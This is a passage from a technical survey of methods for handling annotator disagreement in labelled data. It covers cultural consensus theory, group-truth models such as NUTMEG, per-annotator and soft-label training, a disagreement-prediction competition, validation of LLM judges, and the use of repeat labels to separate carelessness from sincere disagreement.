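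Romney and colleagues applied the test to interviews in urban Guatemala about 27 diseases. For the answers about whether each disease was contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, so the informants evidently shared a belief. For the answers about whether each disease needed "hot" or "cold" medicine, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores on the first. The 12 with positive scores also failed the test when analyzed separately. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent shared belief about hot and cold medicines.

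However, a dataset can pass the test and still contain two sincere groups. In the invented crowd of ten, annotators on the same side always agree, which gives a corrected rate of 1. Annotators on opposite sides agree on 70% of clips, which gives 0.4. The two largest eigenvalues of the table of corrected rates are 8.4 and 1.6, a ratio of 5.3. That is about the same as for the general knowledge test, and every score is positive. An analyst would conclude that there was one answer key and that the two minority annotators knew only about half of it.

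The test works better when the groups are closer in size or disagree more often. If the same crowd split five against five, the eigenvalues would be 7 and 3, and the ratio would fall below the threshold. If the two sides disagreed on more than half of the clips, the minority's scores would turn negative. A small group that shares most of the majority's views is the hardest to detect, and many emotion and preference datasets are likely to contain such a group.

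Romney and colleagues say their theory assumes a shared belief system, "not idiosyncratic preferences", and that researchers would need other models for such preferences.

### Several answer keys

Mueller and Veinott's method estimates several answer keys at once. It randomly assigns people to a fixed number of groups, then alternates between estimating each group's answer key and moving people to the group that fits them best. The analyst repeats this with different numbers of groups and chooses the number using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favors a good fit but penalizes each extra parameter.

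They illustrate it with 19 votes in the US Senate on matters of interest to trade unions. The first factor accounted for 92% of the variance, 25 times as much as the second, but more than half of the senators had negative scores, so the old test could show only that there was no consensus. The new method found four groups without using data on party membership: a group of 30 Democrats, two groups of 39 and 15 Republicans, and a mixed group of 14 Democrats, one independent and one Republican.

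In the Guatemalan hot-and-cold data, the method found two groups where Romney and colleagues had found no shared belief. The groups agreed about 13 diseases and disagreed about 14. For those 14, one group tended to assign hot treatments to contagious diseases and the other to non-contagious ones. Mueller and Veinott had selected these diseases because the groups gave opposite answers about them, so the opposite directions are less striking. The link with contagion is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it.

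These two groups may not each have an answer key, though, because the version of the model that Mueller and Veinott used for the disease data allows a group to be split on any question, with say 60% of its members answering "hot". For the Senate they used a stricter version, in which a group has one answer to each question and every member departs from it 5% of the time.

Later work extended the theory to rating scales. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) models continuous scores, and *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) models ordered ratings. The ordinal version estimates separate consensus ratings for each subgroup, along with response biases, item difficulty and how much each person knows. It could in principle represent both two groups who feel differently about a song and individuals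 who give high ratings more readily, differences that a single-truth model conflates.

Other researchers have worked on choosing the number of groups. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, offer an alternative to the eigenvalue ratio for checking whether one culture is enough. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) points out that the eigenvalue method assumes few missing answers, which rules out most crowdsourced data. It instead uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the number of groups grow to fit the data. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) adds features from a neural network so the model can predict each group's consensus about things nobody has rated.

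### Schools of thought

The groups of workers who share a right answer can change from task to task. For example, two workers may agree about which photographs are beautiful but disagree about what counts as a computer. Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, therefore cluster the answers to each task separately. They treat a worker's answers to a task as a list of numbers, and the probability that two workers belong to the same group falls as the distance between their lists grows. They add up these probabilities for each worker to get the expected size of that worker's group, so they don't need to decide who is in which group or how many groups there are.

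They then assume that

size of worker *i*'s group on task *k* ≈ λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>k</sub>

where λ<sub>i</sub> is the worker's reliability and μ<sub>k</sub> is the task's clarity. Reliable workers tend to be in large groups, and clear tasks tend to produce them. No correct answer appears anywhere in the formula.

Tian and Zhu collected answers from 402 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom completed nine tasks. In three tasks, workers said which of 12 images contained sky, a building or a computer. In four, they counted objects in a picture. In the other two, they picked the six most beautiful of 12 images. Even the sky task produced distinct groups, including one that didn't count the view from the Moon as sky. In the beauty tasks, almost every worker gave a different answer and there were almost no groups, partly because there are 924 ways to choose six images from 12.

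Clarity did not distinguish matters of taste from difficult questions of fact. The beauty tasks scored 12.4 and 11.8, but the least clear task, at 10.2, was counting 27 apples half hidden in a tree, which has a correct answer that people find hard to establish. Low clarity shows that answers are scattered, but not whether one of them is right.

The reliability score has a similar limit, since it measures how many other workers share a worker's view. One picture showed 65 human-shaped drawings, and some workers answered that it contained no humans. That is a defensible reading of the question, and quite possibly the more literal one. Tian and Zhu note with approval that their method always ranks the workers who answered 65 above those who answered 0, because more workers answered 65.

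An unusual taste in photographs would have lowered a worker's reliability score very little in this experiment. The fitting procedure weights each task in proportion to its clarity, and the published clarity scores imply that the two beauty tasks together supplied about 2% of a typical worker's reliability, while the three clearest tasks supplied about 80%. The reliability scores helped identify careful workers. The ten most reliable workers' counts averaged 65, 5, 8 and 26, against true values of 65, 5, 8 and 27, while the median of the whole crowd was 60, 5, 8 and 24. But this success came from the tasks with definite answers. In a dataset made up only of beauty judgements, the same formula would score workers only by how many people shared their taste.

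### A classifier for each annotator

Two years earlier, Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, had found groups of annotators without putting groups into their model. They place each image at a point x<sub>i</sub> in a space of a few unnamed features. Every annotator has their own way of weighing the features, w<sub>j</sub>, and their own threshold for saying "yes", τ<sub>j</sub>:

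P(annotator *j* says "yes" to image *i*) = Φ(w<sub>j</sub> · x<sub>i</sub> − τ<sub>j</sub>)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Careful annotators have large weights, so their answers change sharply at the boundary between "yes" and "no". The model estimates the image positions, weights and thresholds from the yes-or-no labels.

In one experiment, annotators sorted 200 pictures of invented creatures into two classes. Some were told to go by height and others by colour. The model recovered two features that roughly matched height and colour, and two clusters of annotators that matched the two instructions. In another experiment, 40 annotators per photograph said whether it showed a duck. The model found one group that accepted only ducks, a second that also accepted grebes, and a third that also accepted both grebes and geese.

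Welinder and colleagues call these groups schools of thought, but their model still gives each image one true class. Annotators who accept grebes as ducks count as wrong, and the model identifies them to correct for their errors. This worked quite well for ducks, with 75.4% of labels correct compared with 68.3% for majority vote and 60.4% for GLAD. It would be less appropriate for questions of taste. In the creature experiment, some annotators had misunderstood the instructions and reversed their labels, and the model reversed them back. If they had been choosing the prettier creature, the same step would have turned sincere opposite preferences into support for the majority.

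The formula describes differences of taste rather well if the true class is left out. One person's weights might favour warmth in a chatbot's answer and another's accuracy, and neither set has to be the correct one. Tian and Zhu doubt that straight-line boundaries and bell-curve priors fit real annotators. They also found that the result depended on the starting point. From some starting points, the model rated the people who saw no humans in the drawings as the more reliable group, which also changed its estimate for the apple-counting task.

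### NUTMEG

NUTMEG, which Ivey and colleagues tested against older methods on a simulated crowd, gives each item a separate true label for each predefined group of annotators. It assumes beforehand that all labels are equally likely. Like MACE, it treats each answer as either good faith or spam and uses the same kind of prior on competence. An annotator answering in good faith always gives the true label for their own group, rather than one shared by everyone as in MACE. An annotator who is spamming ignores the item.

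The model treats the groups' true labels as independent, and each annotator belongs to a single group and has their own competence and spamming habits. The likelihood therefore splits into one part per group, and fitting the model amounts to running MACE on each group separately. This keeps the majority from outvoting a minority, which is the model's strength, but its main weakness is that the minority gets no help from the majority's labels on the many items where the two would agree.

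In the simulation, with a 20% minority and five labels per item, about a third of items would have no label from a minority annotator, and another 41% would have exactly one. When an item has only one, the model's estimate of the minority's view is that person's answer, even if it is spam. When an item has none, NUTMEG finds other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answers and averages the missing group's labels on those items. If the minority usually agrees with the majority, this mostly fills the gaps with the majority's view.

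Even so, NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's true labels without a significant loss of accuracy on the majority's. Accuracy on the minority's labels fell by an average of 4.2% as the spam rate rose from 0 to 25%. NUTMEG also estimated annotators' competence more accurately than MACE did. However, it overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was rare, because a little spam then looks like a difference of opinion, and underestimated it when disagreement was very common.

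A second simulation varied the size of the minority, with 10% spam and disagreement on 20% of the items. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its true labels. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough. Both settings supply an average of 1.5 minority labels per item, so what matters is how many labels the minority itself contributes. For comparison, a method that ignored groups and recovered the majority's view perfectly would have scored 80% for the minority, since the groups agreed on 80% of items.

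These simulations suit the model because they follow its assumptions. The groups are known exactly, and everyone in a group who tries gives the same answer.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on POPQUORN, a dataset in which people of known age, gender, race and education rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. They reduced the five-point ratings to two labels and ran NUTMEG separately for each of the four characteristics. They then trained language models on the results and compared each group's predicted labels with those given by new annotators from the same group.

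On politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closer to the groups' actual answers than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or every annotator's raw labels. The methods did not differ significantly on offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions about offensiveness in this dataset don't vary systematically by demographic group. When they read the texts, they found many on which individuals could easily differ, such as encouraging remarks that contained swearing.

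The politeness result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing spam. The models trained on majority votes and on MACE's labels made a single prediction for all groups, while the NUTMEG model had a separate output for each group. A model with separate outputs trained on each group's plain majority vote would have been a more informative comparison.

### Demographic groups and inferred groups

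NUTMEG needs someone to assign the annotators to groups. Demographic groups exist before labeling starts, so if women and men disagree about an item, the analyst didn't create the difference by sorting people according to their answers. Because these groups have names, it's also possible to recruit more people from an underrepresented one. But demographics may have little to do with the disagreement. Ivey and colleagues cite several studies in which demographics explained a substantial part of the variation in labels and one in which they explained little.

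Suppose the invented crowd consists of five men and five women, and the two people with the minority sense of humour are one man and one woman. If the crowd is grouped by gender, each of them disagrees with the other four people in their group. NUTMEG would then give both a competence of about 0.4, the same as MACE gave them without groups. Although the two agree on every clip, NUTMEG doesn't compare them because they are in different groups.

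Grouping people by their answers would put these two together. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose a simple way to do this using only anonymous annotator numbers. They measure how much each pair of annotators agree on the items both have labelled, using Cohen's kappa, or a measure of overlap when annotators can choose several labels. They then cluster the annotators with the standard *k*-means algorithm. Each cluster's majority vote becomes its label for an item, and a language model learns to predict every cluster's label. For example, 11 people who labelled the sentiment of Nigerian Pidgin posts formed clusters of three, three and five.

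Belay and colleagues studied 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In most of them, the same few people had labelled every item, so there was nothing to cluster. In the 15 where they did form clusters, they trained one model per cluster and combined the models' predictions by vote. This scored higher than training on majority-vote labels in 11 of the 15 datasets, and higher than training one model per annotator in 11.

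Some of these gains have little to do with annotators' perspectives. The score was macro-F1, which averages the accuracy of predictions across labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. In three of the datasets, the majority-vote model scored almost exactly what a model would get by giving every text the most common label:

| Dataset | Same label for every text | Majority-vote model | Clustered models |
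|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin, sentiment | 23.7 | 23.5 | 51.4 |
| Mozambican Portuguese, sentiment | 26.5 | 26.5 | 56.3 |
| English, hate speech | 47.5 | 47.4 | 69.5 |

The improvements in these cases are large because the baseline models had apparently learned nothing in training. The paper also reports two different scores for some results, such as 64.0 and 73.7 for the clustered models on Tigrinya hate speech.

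A deeper problem is that Belay and colleagues scored the final predictions against the original majority vote. A high score therefore means that the clusters together predicted the majority well, and it would be just as high if the method had lost every minority view. The researchers suggest that future work should test against the full range of annotators' labels.

The number of clusters is also chosen for convenience. They set it to the smallest number of labels that any item has, usually three, and recommend an odd number to avoid ties. Having three labels per item doesn't imply that there are three points of view. *k*-means also assigns every annotator to a cluster, including those who agree with no one else.

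Inferring groups from agreement can also be circular. Two people who click at random on yes-or-no questions will agree on at least eight out of ten shared items 5.5% of the time. GoEmotions had 82 raters, which makes 3,321 pairs, so if each pair shared ten items and everyone clicked at random, about 180 pairs would agree that closely. An algorithm that groups people by agreement will pick out such pairs, and agreement within its clusters will look high. An analyst can check for this by forming the clusters on some items and measuring agreement on others, although a cluster of people who share a misunderstanding would still pass.

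Ivey and colleagues say that NUTMEG could use inferred groups instead of demographic ones, but they didn't test this. NUTMEG with inferred groups would suit datasets that have no information about the annotators except who gave which label.

### Disagreement inside a group

All these group-truth models still assume a shared truth, but within each group instead of across all annotators. NUTMEG assumes that people in the same group never sincerely disagree, though Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more than this. They also note that their term "spam" covers any departure from the group's label, whether or not the annotator was careless.

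Assigning one true label to each group can exaggerate or hide differences between groups. Suppose 60% of younger annotators and 40% of older ones find a joke offensive. With enough labels, the model will infer "offensive" for the younger group and "not offensive" for the older one, which makes a difference of 20 percentage points look like complete opposition. If the shares were 95% and 60%, both groups would get the label "offensive", and a difference of 35 points would disappear. In the first case, 40% of each group also disagree with the label inferred for their own group.

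Lone dissenters do worst under methods that choose the number of groups from the data, because a new group has to improve the fit by more than the penalty for its extra parameters, and one person rarely improves it enough. In Mueller and Veinott's analysis of the Senate, each extra group added 19 parameters, which by the usual BIC formula adds about 87 points to the score with 100 senators. Each vote that the new group explains and the old one didn't lowers the score by about 6 points. A single senator would therefore have to differ from the nearest group on at least 15 of the 19 votes to get their own group, while two senators who voted identically would need to differ from it on about eight. The same unusual voting record can therefore count as error or as a point of view, depending on whether somebody else shares it.

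Allowing more groups protects more dissenters but leaves less data for each group. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 have a 95% chance of settling a true-or-false question with 99% confidence. Four groups would need 36 such people per item, but many of the datasets in Belay and colleagues' study have only three. Clustering doesn't solve the shortage, as one of the three clusters in the Nigerian Pidgin data had labels for only 1,266 of about 11,200 training texts.

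Combining characteristics leaves even fewer annotators in each group. Two genders, three age bands, four racial groups and three levels of education make 72 combinations, so a crowd of 150 would average about two annotators per combination. Ivey and colleagues avoided this by analysing one characteristic at a time, but each annotator then has four competence scores, and the same answer from an older woman can count as sincere when she is grouped with women and as spam when she is grouped with older people.

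In the extreme case, each annotator could form a group of one. Every answer would then match its group's truth, so the model could fit random clicks as well as careful answers.

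## How can a system be trained and scored if annotators may all be right?

Predicting labels that a model hasn't seen is a harder test than fitting the ones it has. If Ann's answers on 500 clips help predict her answer on the next one, she has a consistent way of judging clips, even if nobody shares it. Some systems predict each annotator's answer and others predict how a group's answers would divide, both without inferring a true label.

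### Predicting each annotator's answer

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave a text classifier a separate output for each annotator. A shared language model turns text *i* into a list of 768 numbers, and a small extra layer for annotator *j* turns that list into *p*<sub>j</sub>(*y* | *i*), the probability that *j* would answer *y*. Training minimises

loss = −Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> log *p*<sub>j</sub>(*y*<sub>ij</sub> | *i*)

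where the second sum covers only the annotators who labelled that text. If Ann called a post hateful and Ben didn't, the loss is lowest when Ann's output favours "hateful" and Ben's favours "not hateful", so the system can fit both. Every label also trains the shared part, which means that Ann's output benefits from texts she never saw.

They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with 18 annotators and about three labels per post. The measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the system flagged. The model with separate outputs scored 59.5 at predicting the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels. Eighteen unconnected classifiers, one per annotator, scored 53.5 because each learned from only one person's labels.

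The majority label is an odd target for such a system because it comes from only the three or so people who happened to label a post, while the system predicts the votes of all 18. If 40% of a large pool would call a post hateful, a majority of three random members will call it hateful 35% of the time, and a system that predicted everyone correctly would still be marked wrong in those cases.

On the emotion labels in GoEmotions, separate outputs did better than majority-label training for joy and sadness, and worse for the other four emotions tested. Some outputs had no examples of an emotion to learn from, because 29 of the 82 annotators had supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels and fear made up only 1.6% of an average annotator's answers. When those 29 annotators were excluded, separate outputs did better on four of the six emotions, but by less than one point each, well within the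 variation between runs.

Annotator embeddings need less data per person. An embedding *e*<sub>j</sub> is a short list of numbers that describes annotator *j*, and one output serves everybody:

*p*(*y* | *i*, *j*) = softmax(φ(*h*<sub>i</sub>, *e*<sub>j</sub>))

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the list of numbers for the text, φ is a learned function that combines the two lists, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. The loss is the same as before. People who answer alike end up with similar embeddings, so one person's labels help predict another's. Xu and Jurgens write that this lets the method scale to thousands of annotators with few labels each. They also describe a 2025 successor that generates a small adjustment to a language model for each annotator.

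A large language model can do something similar from a prompt. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) give the model examples of an annotator's past labels and have it predict that person's next label.

### Predicting how the answers divide

A soft label is a training target that gives a probability to each answer. Suppose 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 62 say that it does, 25 that the second sentence is neutral, and 13 that it contradicts the first. The soft label is 62/25/13. Writing *h*<sub>i</sub>(*k*) for the share of people who chose answer *k*, and *p*<sub>i</sub>(*k*) for the system's prediction, the usual training loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

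loss = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> *h*<sub>i</sub>(*k*) log(*h*<sub>i</sub>(*k*) / *p*<sub>i</sub>(*k*))

A prediction of 62/25/13 has a loss of 0 on this item, and a prediction of 98/1/1 has a loss of 0.85. Training on the majority label would instead minimise −log *p*(follows), which is 0.48 for the accurate prediction and 0.02 for the overconfident one.

The soft-label loss is closely related to the per-annotator loss because, apart from a constant, it equals the average of −log *p*<sub>i</sub>(*y*<sub>ij</sub>) over the people who labelled the item. Soft-label training therefore amounts to training the system on every individual answer without the annotators' identities. The system can learn that a quarter of people will say "neutral", but not whether Ben will.

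### What goes wrong when one label is the standard

The same two predictions show how scoring against a single label can reverse a ranking. The squared error here is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted and target probabilities:

| Prediction | Top answer | Squared error against the majority label | Squared error against the actual split |
|---|---|---|---|
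| 62/25/13 | Matches majority | 0.224 | 0 |
| 98/1/1 | Matches majority | 0.001 | 0.202 |

Accuracy can't tell the two systems apart, and the squared error against the majority label favours the one that is wrong about people.

Expected calibration error has the same problem. It compares a system's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer matches the majority. If annotators split 62/25/13 on every item, a system that predicts this split exactly is 62% confident and matches the majority every time, so it counts as underconfident by 38 percentage points. In Kohli's tests, soft-label training had a worse calibration error than majority-label training (0.098 against 0.036) but did better on all four measures that used the full distribution of answers.

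Ratings on a scale need a measure that penalises near misses less than larger errors. If everyone rates a clip 3 out of 6, a measure that treats the points as separate categories scores predictions of 4 and 6 as equally wrong. The Wasserstein distance multiplies each amount of misplaced probability by how far it has to move, so it is 1 for a prediction of 4 and 3 for a prediction of 6.

### How many annotators each measure needs

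Kohli used 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 labels each to find out how many annotators soft-label training requires. It might need no more than a majority vote does, because label smoothing softens every majority label by a fixed amount and requires no extra labels. With three possible answers, for example, the target might always be 80% for the majority answer and 10% for each of the others.

Smoothing made predictions closer to people's answers on average, but it didn't help the system identify which items people disagreed on. Kohli measured this by the correlation between how spread out the system's predictions are and how spread out people's answers are (entropy correlation). The correlation was 0.487 with majority labels, between 0.446 and 0.489 with five strengths of smoothing, and 0.643 with soft labels.

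Kohli then built soft labels from random subsets of the annotators, and repeated the experiment on the chatbot safety ratings in DICES-990. The table gives the share of the improvement over majority-label training that each number of annotators achieved, where 100% is the improvement from using all of them:

| Annotators per item | Sentence pairs, KL divergence | Sentence pairs, entropy correlation | Safety ratings, KL divergence | Safety ratings, entropy correlation |
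|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

About ten annotators are enough to match the distribution of answers fairly well, but identifying the divisive items takes 20 to 50. KL divergence, which measures the match, depends mostly on the share of the most common answer, which a few people can estimate. Entropy, which measures how divisive an item is, also depends on the smaller shares. If answers to an item split 62/25/13, three people will all agree about a quarter of the time, which makes the item look clear-cut.

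Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021) warn in *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* that three to ten annotators are far too few to sample opinion about an item reliably. This is compatible with the 81% in the first row, because a system trained on 2,179 items can average out some of the sampling error in each item's labels. Weerasoriya and colleagues average explicitly by grouping items with similar answers and giving each item its group's distribution of answers.

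Kohli's figures may be slightly optimistic, because the experiments always used all 100 labels to decide when to stop training. The experiments also held the number of items fixed, so they don't show whether a team that can afford 20,000 labels should buy ten for each of 2,000 items or two for each of 10,000.

### A competition on predicting disagreement

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that tested both approaches. Fifteen teams predicted the distribution of answers, each annotator's answer, or both, on four datasets. The next table shows the errors in predicting individual annotators' answers for the top three teams overall and for a baseline that always gives the most common answer. For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong answers, with partial credit on inference because annotators could choose several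 labels. For the two rating scales, the error is the average distance from the annotator's score as a fraction of the scale.

| Dataset | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Baseline | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 | 872 | 37 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 186 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrase, −5 to 5 | 4 | 500 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
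| Inference, three labels | 4 | 483 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL and DeMeVa prompt large language models with an annotator's past answers, while twinhter trains a smaller model on text-annotator pairs. All three did very well on paraphrase and fairly well on inference, where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their answers. An explanation can reveal the label, so these results may not hold for items without explanations.

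On irony, only Opt-ICL was significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the irony dataset difficult. The sarcasm results make that doubtful, because the sarcasm dataset had more annotators and fewer labels from each, yet Opt-ICL cut the baseline's error on it by a third.

Opt-ICL improved greatly with an annotator's past answers, while demographic details made a negligible difference. Another team's smaller model did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. Predicting individual annotators' answers also seems to help with predicting the distribution of labels, since the top three teams obtained their distributions by adding up individual predictions. But a team that used no information about annotators tied for first place in predicting the distribution of irony labels.

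Every annotator in the test data had also supplied training labels, so the competition didn't test how well these systems would predict the answers of new annotators.

### The four parts of a score

Numerical affective ratings can differ for reasons that a simple distribution of scores doesn't separate. One can write annotator *j*'s score for item *i* on occasion *t* as

score<sub>ijt</sub> = μ<sub>i</sub> + *a*<sub>j</sub> + *r*<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ijt</sub>

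The item average μ<sub>i</sub> is the average score annotators give item *i*. The offset *a*<sub>j</sub> is how far annotator *j*'s scores are above or below other people's across all items. The personal reaction *r*<sub>ij</sub> is how much higher or lower annotator *j* consistently scores item *i* than the first two parts predict. The momentary noise ε<sub>ijt</sub> covers whatever would change if the same person rated the item again, such as a slip of the mouse. To keep the parts distinct, the offsets add up to 0 over annotators, and the reactions add up to 0 over annotators for each item and over items for each annotator.

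Suppose Ann and Ben rate the arousal of three clips from 1 to 9. Ann's average is 5 and Ben's is 6, so their offsets are −0.5 and +0.5:

| Clip | Ann | Ben | Item average | Remainder for Ann | Remainder for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | +1 | −1 |

Ann and Ben order the clips identically, although they never give the same score. The remainders make it look as though Ann found clip 3 unusually exciting and Ben found it unusually dull. But the whole pattern disappears if each person also has a stretch factor. Ann's scores move 1.5 points for every point of difference between the item averages, and Ben's move half a point. With those two factors and the offsets, the formula reproduces all six scores and leaves no personal reactions at all. (As with an offset, Ben's stretch factor might describe his feelings and not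 his use of the scale.)

A system that predicted Ann's scores perfectly would still be off by 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 points if researchers scored it against the item averages. To train a system to predict individuals, researchers can minimise the squared difference between each actual score and the sum of a predicted item average, the annotator's offset and a predicted reaction to the item. The system can learn an annotator's reactions only if they follow a pattern, such as a dislike of loud clips. With one rating per person per clip, researchers can observe only the sum of reaction and noise, and they need repeat ratings to separate the two.

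### Checking an AI judge

Developers validate AI judges by comparing their ratings with people's, usually using one label per item even when several ratings are defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested this practice on 11 rating tasks with nine language models. Judges selected this way performed up to 31% worse than those selected by methods that allow for several acceptable ratings.

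Part of the problem comes from making raters choose one answer. Suppose 30% of people think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 30% think only "not toxic" is, and 40% would accept either. If everyone in the last group picks "not toxic" when forced to choose, 30% of the recorded labels will be "toxic", although 70% of people would accept that label. A judge that would also accept either label but picks "toxic" will seem to disagree with people who would have accepted its answer.

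An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, expresses the process as

*O* = *F*(*E*θ)

where θ gives the share of people with each set of acceptable answers, *E* adds lapses of attention, *F* describes how people choose when they must pick one, and *O* is the resulting distribution of answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without lapses, *O* doesn't determine θ if the task has no way to record "either". They recommend adding such an option or asking raters to mark every reasonable answer. In their simulations, one rating per item on a task with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings on a task without it.

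The earlier version also tests five judges on toxic comments, and the results depend heavily on which labels raters would have accepted. The data didn't record this, so the researchers tried several assumptions. If none of the raters who avoided the "toxic" labels would have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% of them would have accepted it, the figures were 42% and 100%. Mistral Small's figure presumably changed so much because it called almost every comment toxic.

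*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines reports that judges agree with the consensus better than people do. It studies ratings of software documentation using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On messages where six raters disagreed about the explanation of a code change, GPT-4's agreement with their median was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But the median of six scores is less noisy than one person's score, so it is easier to match. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

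Selecting items on which human raters disagree also makes a judge look better than it is. On summaries of code that all three raters had scored differently, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. That rater led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. When items are chosen because two raters disagreed, anyone else will seem to agree with the consensus better than those two. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since superseded, showed no consistent improvement over the original judges.

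A judge's agreement score also depends on who the humans are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. Validating the judge against either panel alone would have hidden this difference.

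### Spam, slips and the choice of an answer

Systems that predict annotators' answers also learn their mistakes. Suppose careful annotators split 62/25/13, with 25% choosing "neutral", but 15% of all annotators click "neutral" without reading. The soft label becomes 53/36/11, and a system that fits the training data perfectly will reproduce it. A system with one output per annotator will learn that these spammers always choose "neutral", which makes them the easiest annotators to predict. If the same spammers labelled the test data, predicting their clicks will improve the system's score.

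Xu and Jurgens caution that models may overfit this kind of noise. Weerasoriya and colleagues call it equally extreme to treat all disagreement as error and to treat all of it as meaningful. Poor predictions for one annotator don't show whether that annotator's disagreement is error or meaningful, because they could result from random clicking or from an unusual taste with too few examples to learn from.

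Even a perfect prediction of people's opinions doesn't settle what a system should do when they disagree. A song recommender can act on its prediction for Ann alone, but a content filter has to show or remove a comment for everyone. If the operator considers showing a toxic comment five times as bad as removing an acceptable one, the filter should remove any comment that more than one in six people find toxic, including one that 30% find toxic. If the operator considers the two errors equally bad, the cutoff is one half and that comment stays up. Annotation can't determine the cutoff, which Guerdan and colleagues call a policy determination.

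Someone must also decide whose opinions count toward the 30%. Xu and Jurgens describe jury learning, in which the user chooses a panel of annotators and the system predicts their votes. This makes the choice of people explicit, whereas an ordinary soft label reflects the opinions of whoever happened to annotate the data.

Items with identical label distributions can also call for different responses. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, distinguish ambiguous items, which lack information that readers need, from "polyphonic" ones, whose meaning is clear but on which people hold different valid views. Annotators might split evenly over an insult that could be a joke between friends, and also over whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech. A chatbot could ask about the context of the insult, but more context wouldn't help with the boomers remark,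 so there it might do better to explain both views.

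## What data and checks can separate carelessness from sincere disagreement?

The most direct way to find out whether annotators meant an answer is to ask them the same question again. In most datasets, each annotator labels each item only once, so the annotator's personal reaction is mixed with momentary noise. Recruiting more annotators doesn't separate the two, because each one adds a new reaction and new noise.

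### Asking the same person again

A second rating helps because the reaction should return and the noise should not. Suppose Ann and Ben belong to a large group that rates the sadness of some clips, and both rate them again a month later. The table shows what remains of their scores after subtracting each clip's average and each person's offset:

| Clip | Ann and Ben, first time | Ann, second time | Ben, second time |
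|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

Ann and Ben looked identical after the first round. With both rounds, and if the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, an analyst can estimate for each person

variance of reactions = average of (first × second)

variance of noise = ½ × average of (first − second)²

These come to 2.25 and 0.25 for Ann, so personal reactions account for 90% of the variation in her remainders. Ben's figures are 0 and 2.5, which means that his are all noise. (Four clips are far too few for a real estimate.)

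Repeat labels also separate the two people in the invented crowd whom Dawid-Skene could not tell apart, the careful minority annotator and the person who watched only 40% of the clips. If they label the clips again, the careful annotator repeats every answer and the inattentive one repeats about 58%. But a high repeat rate doesn't prove that someone was paying attention, because a spammer who always clicks "not funny" also repeats every answer.

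### How consistent people are

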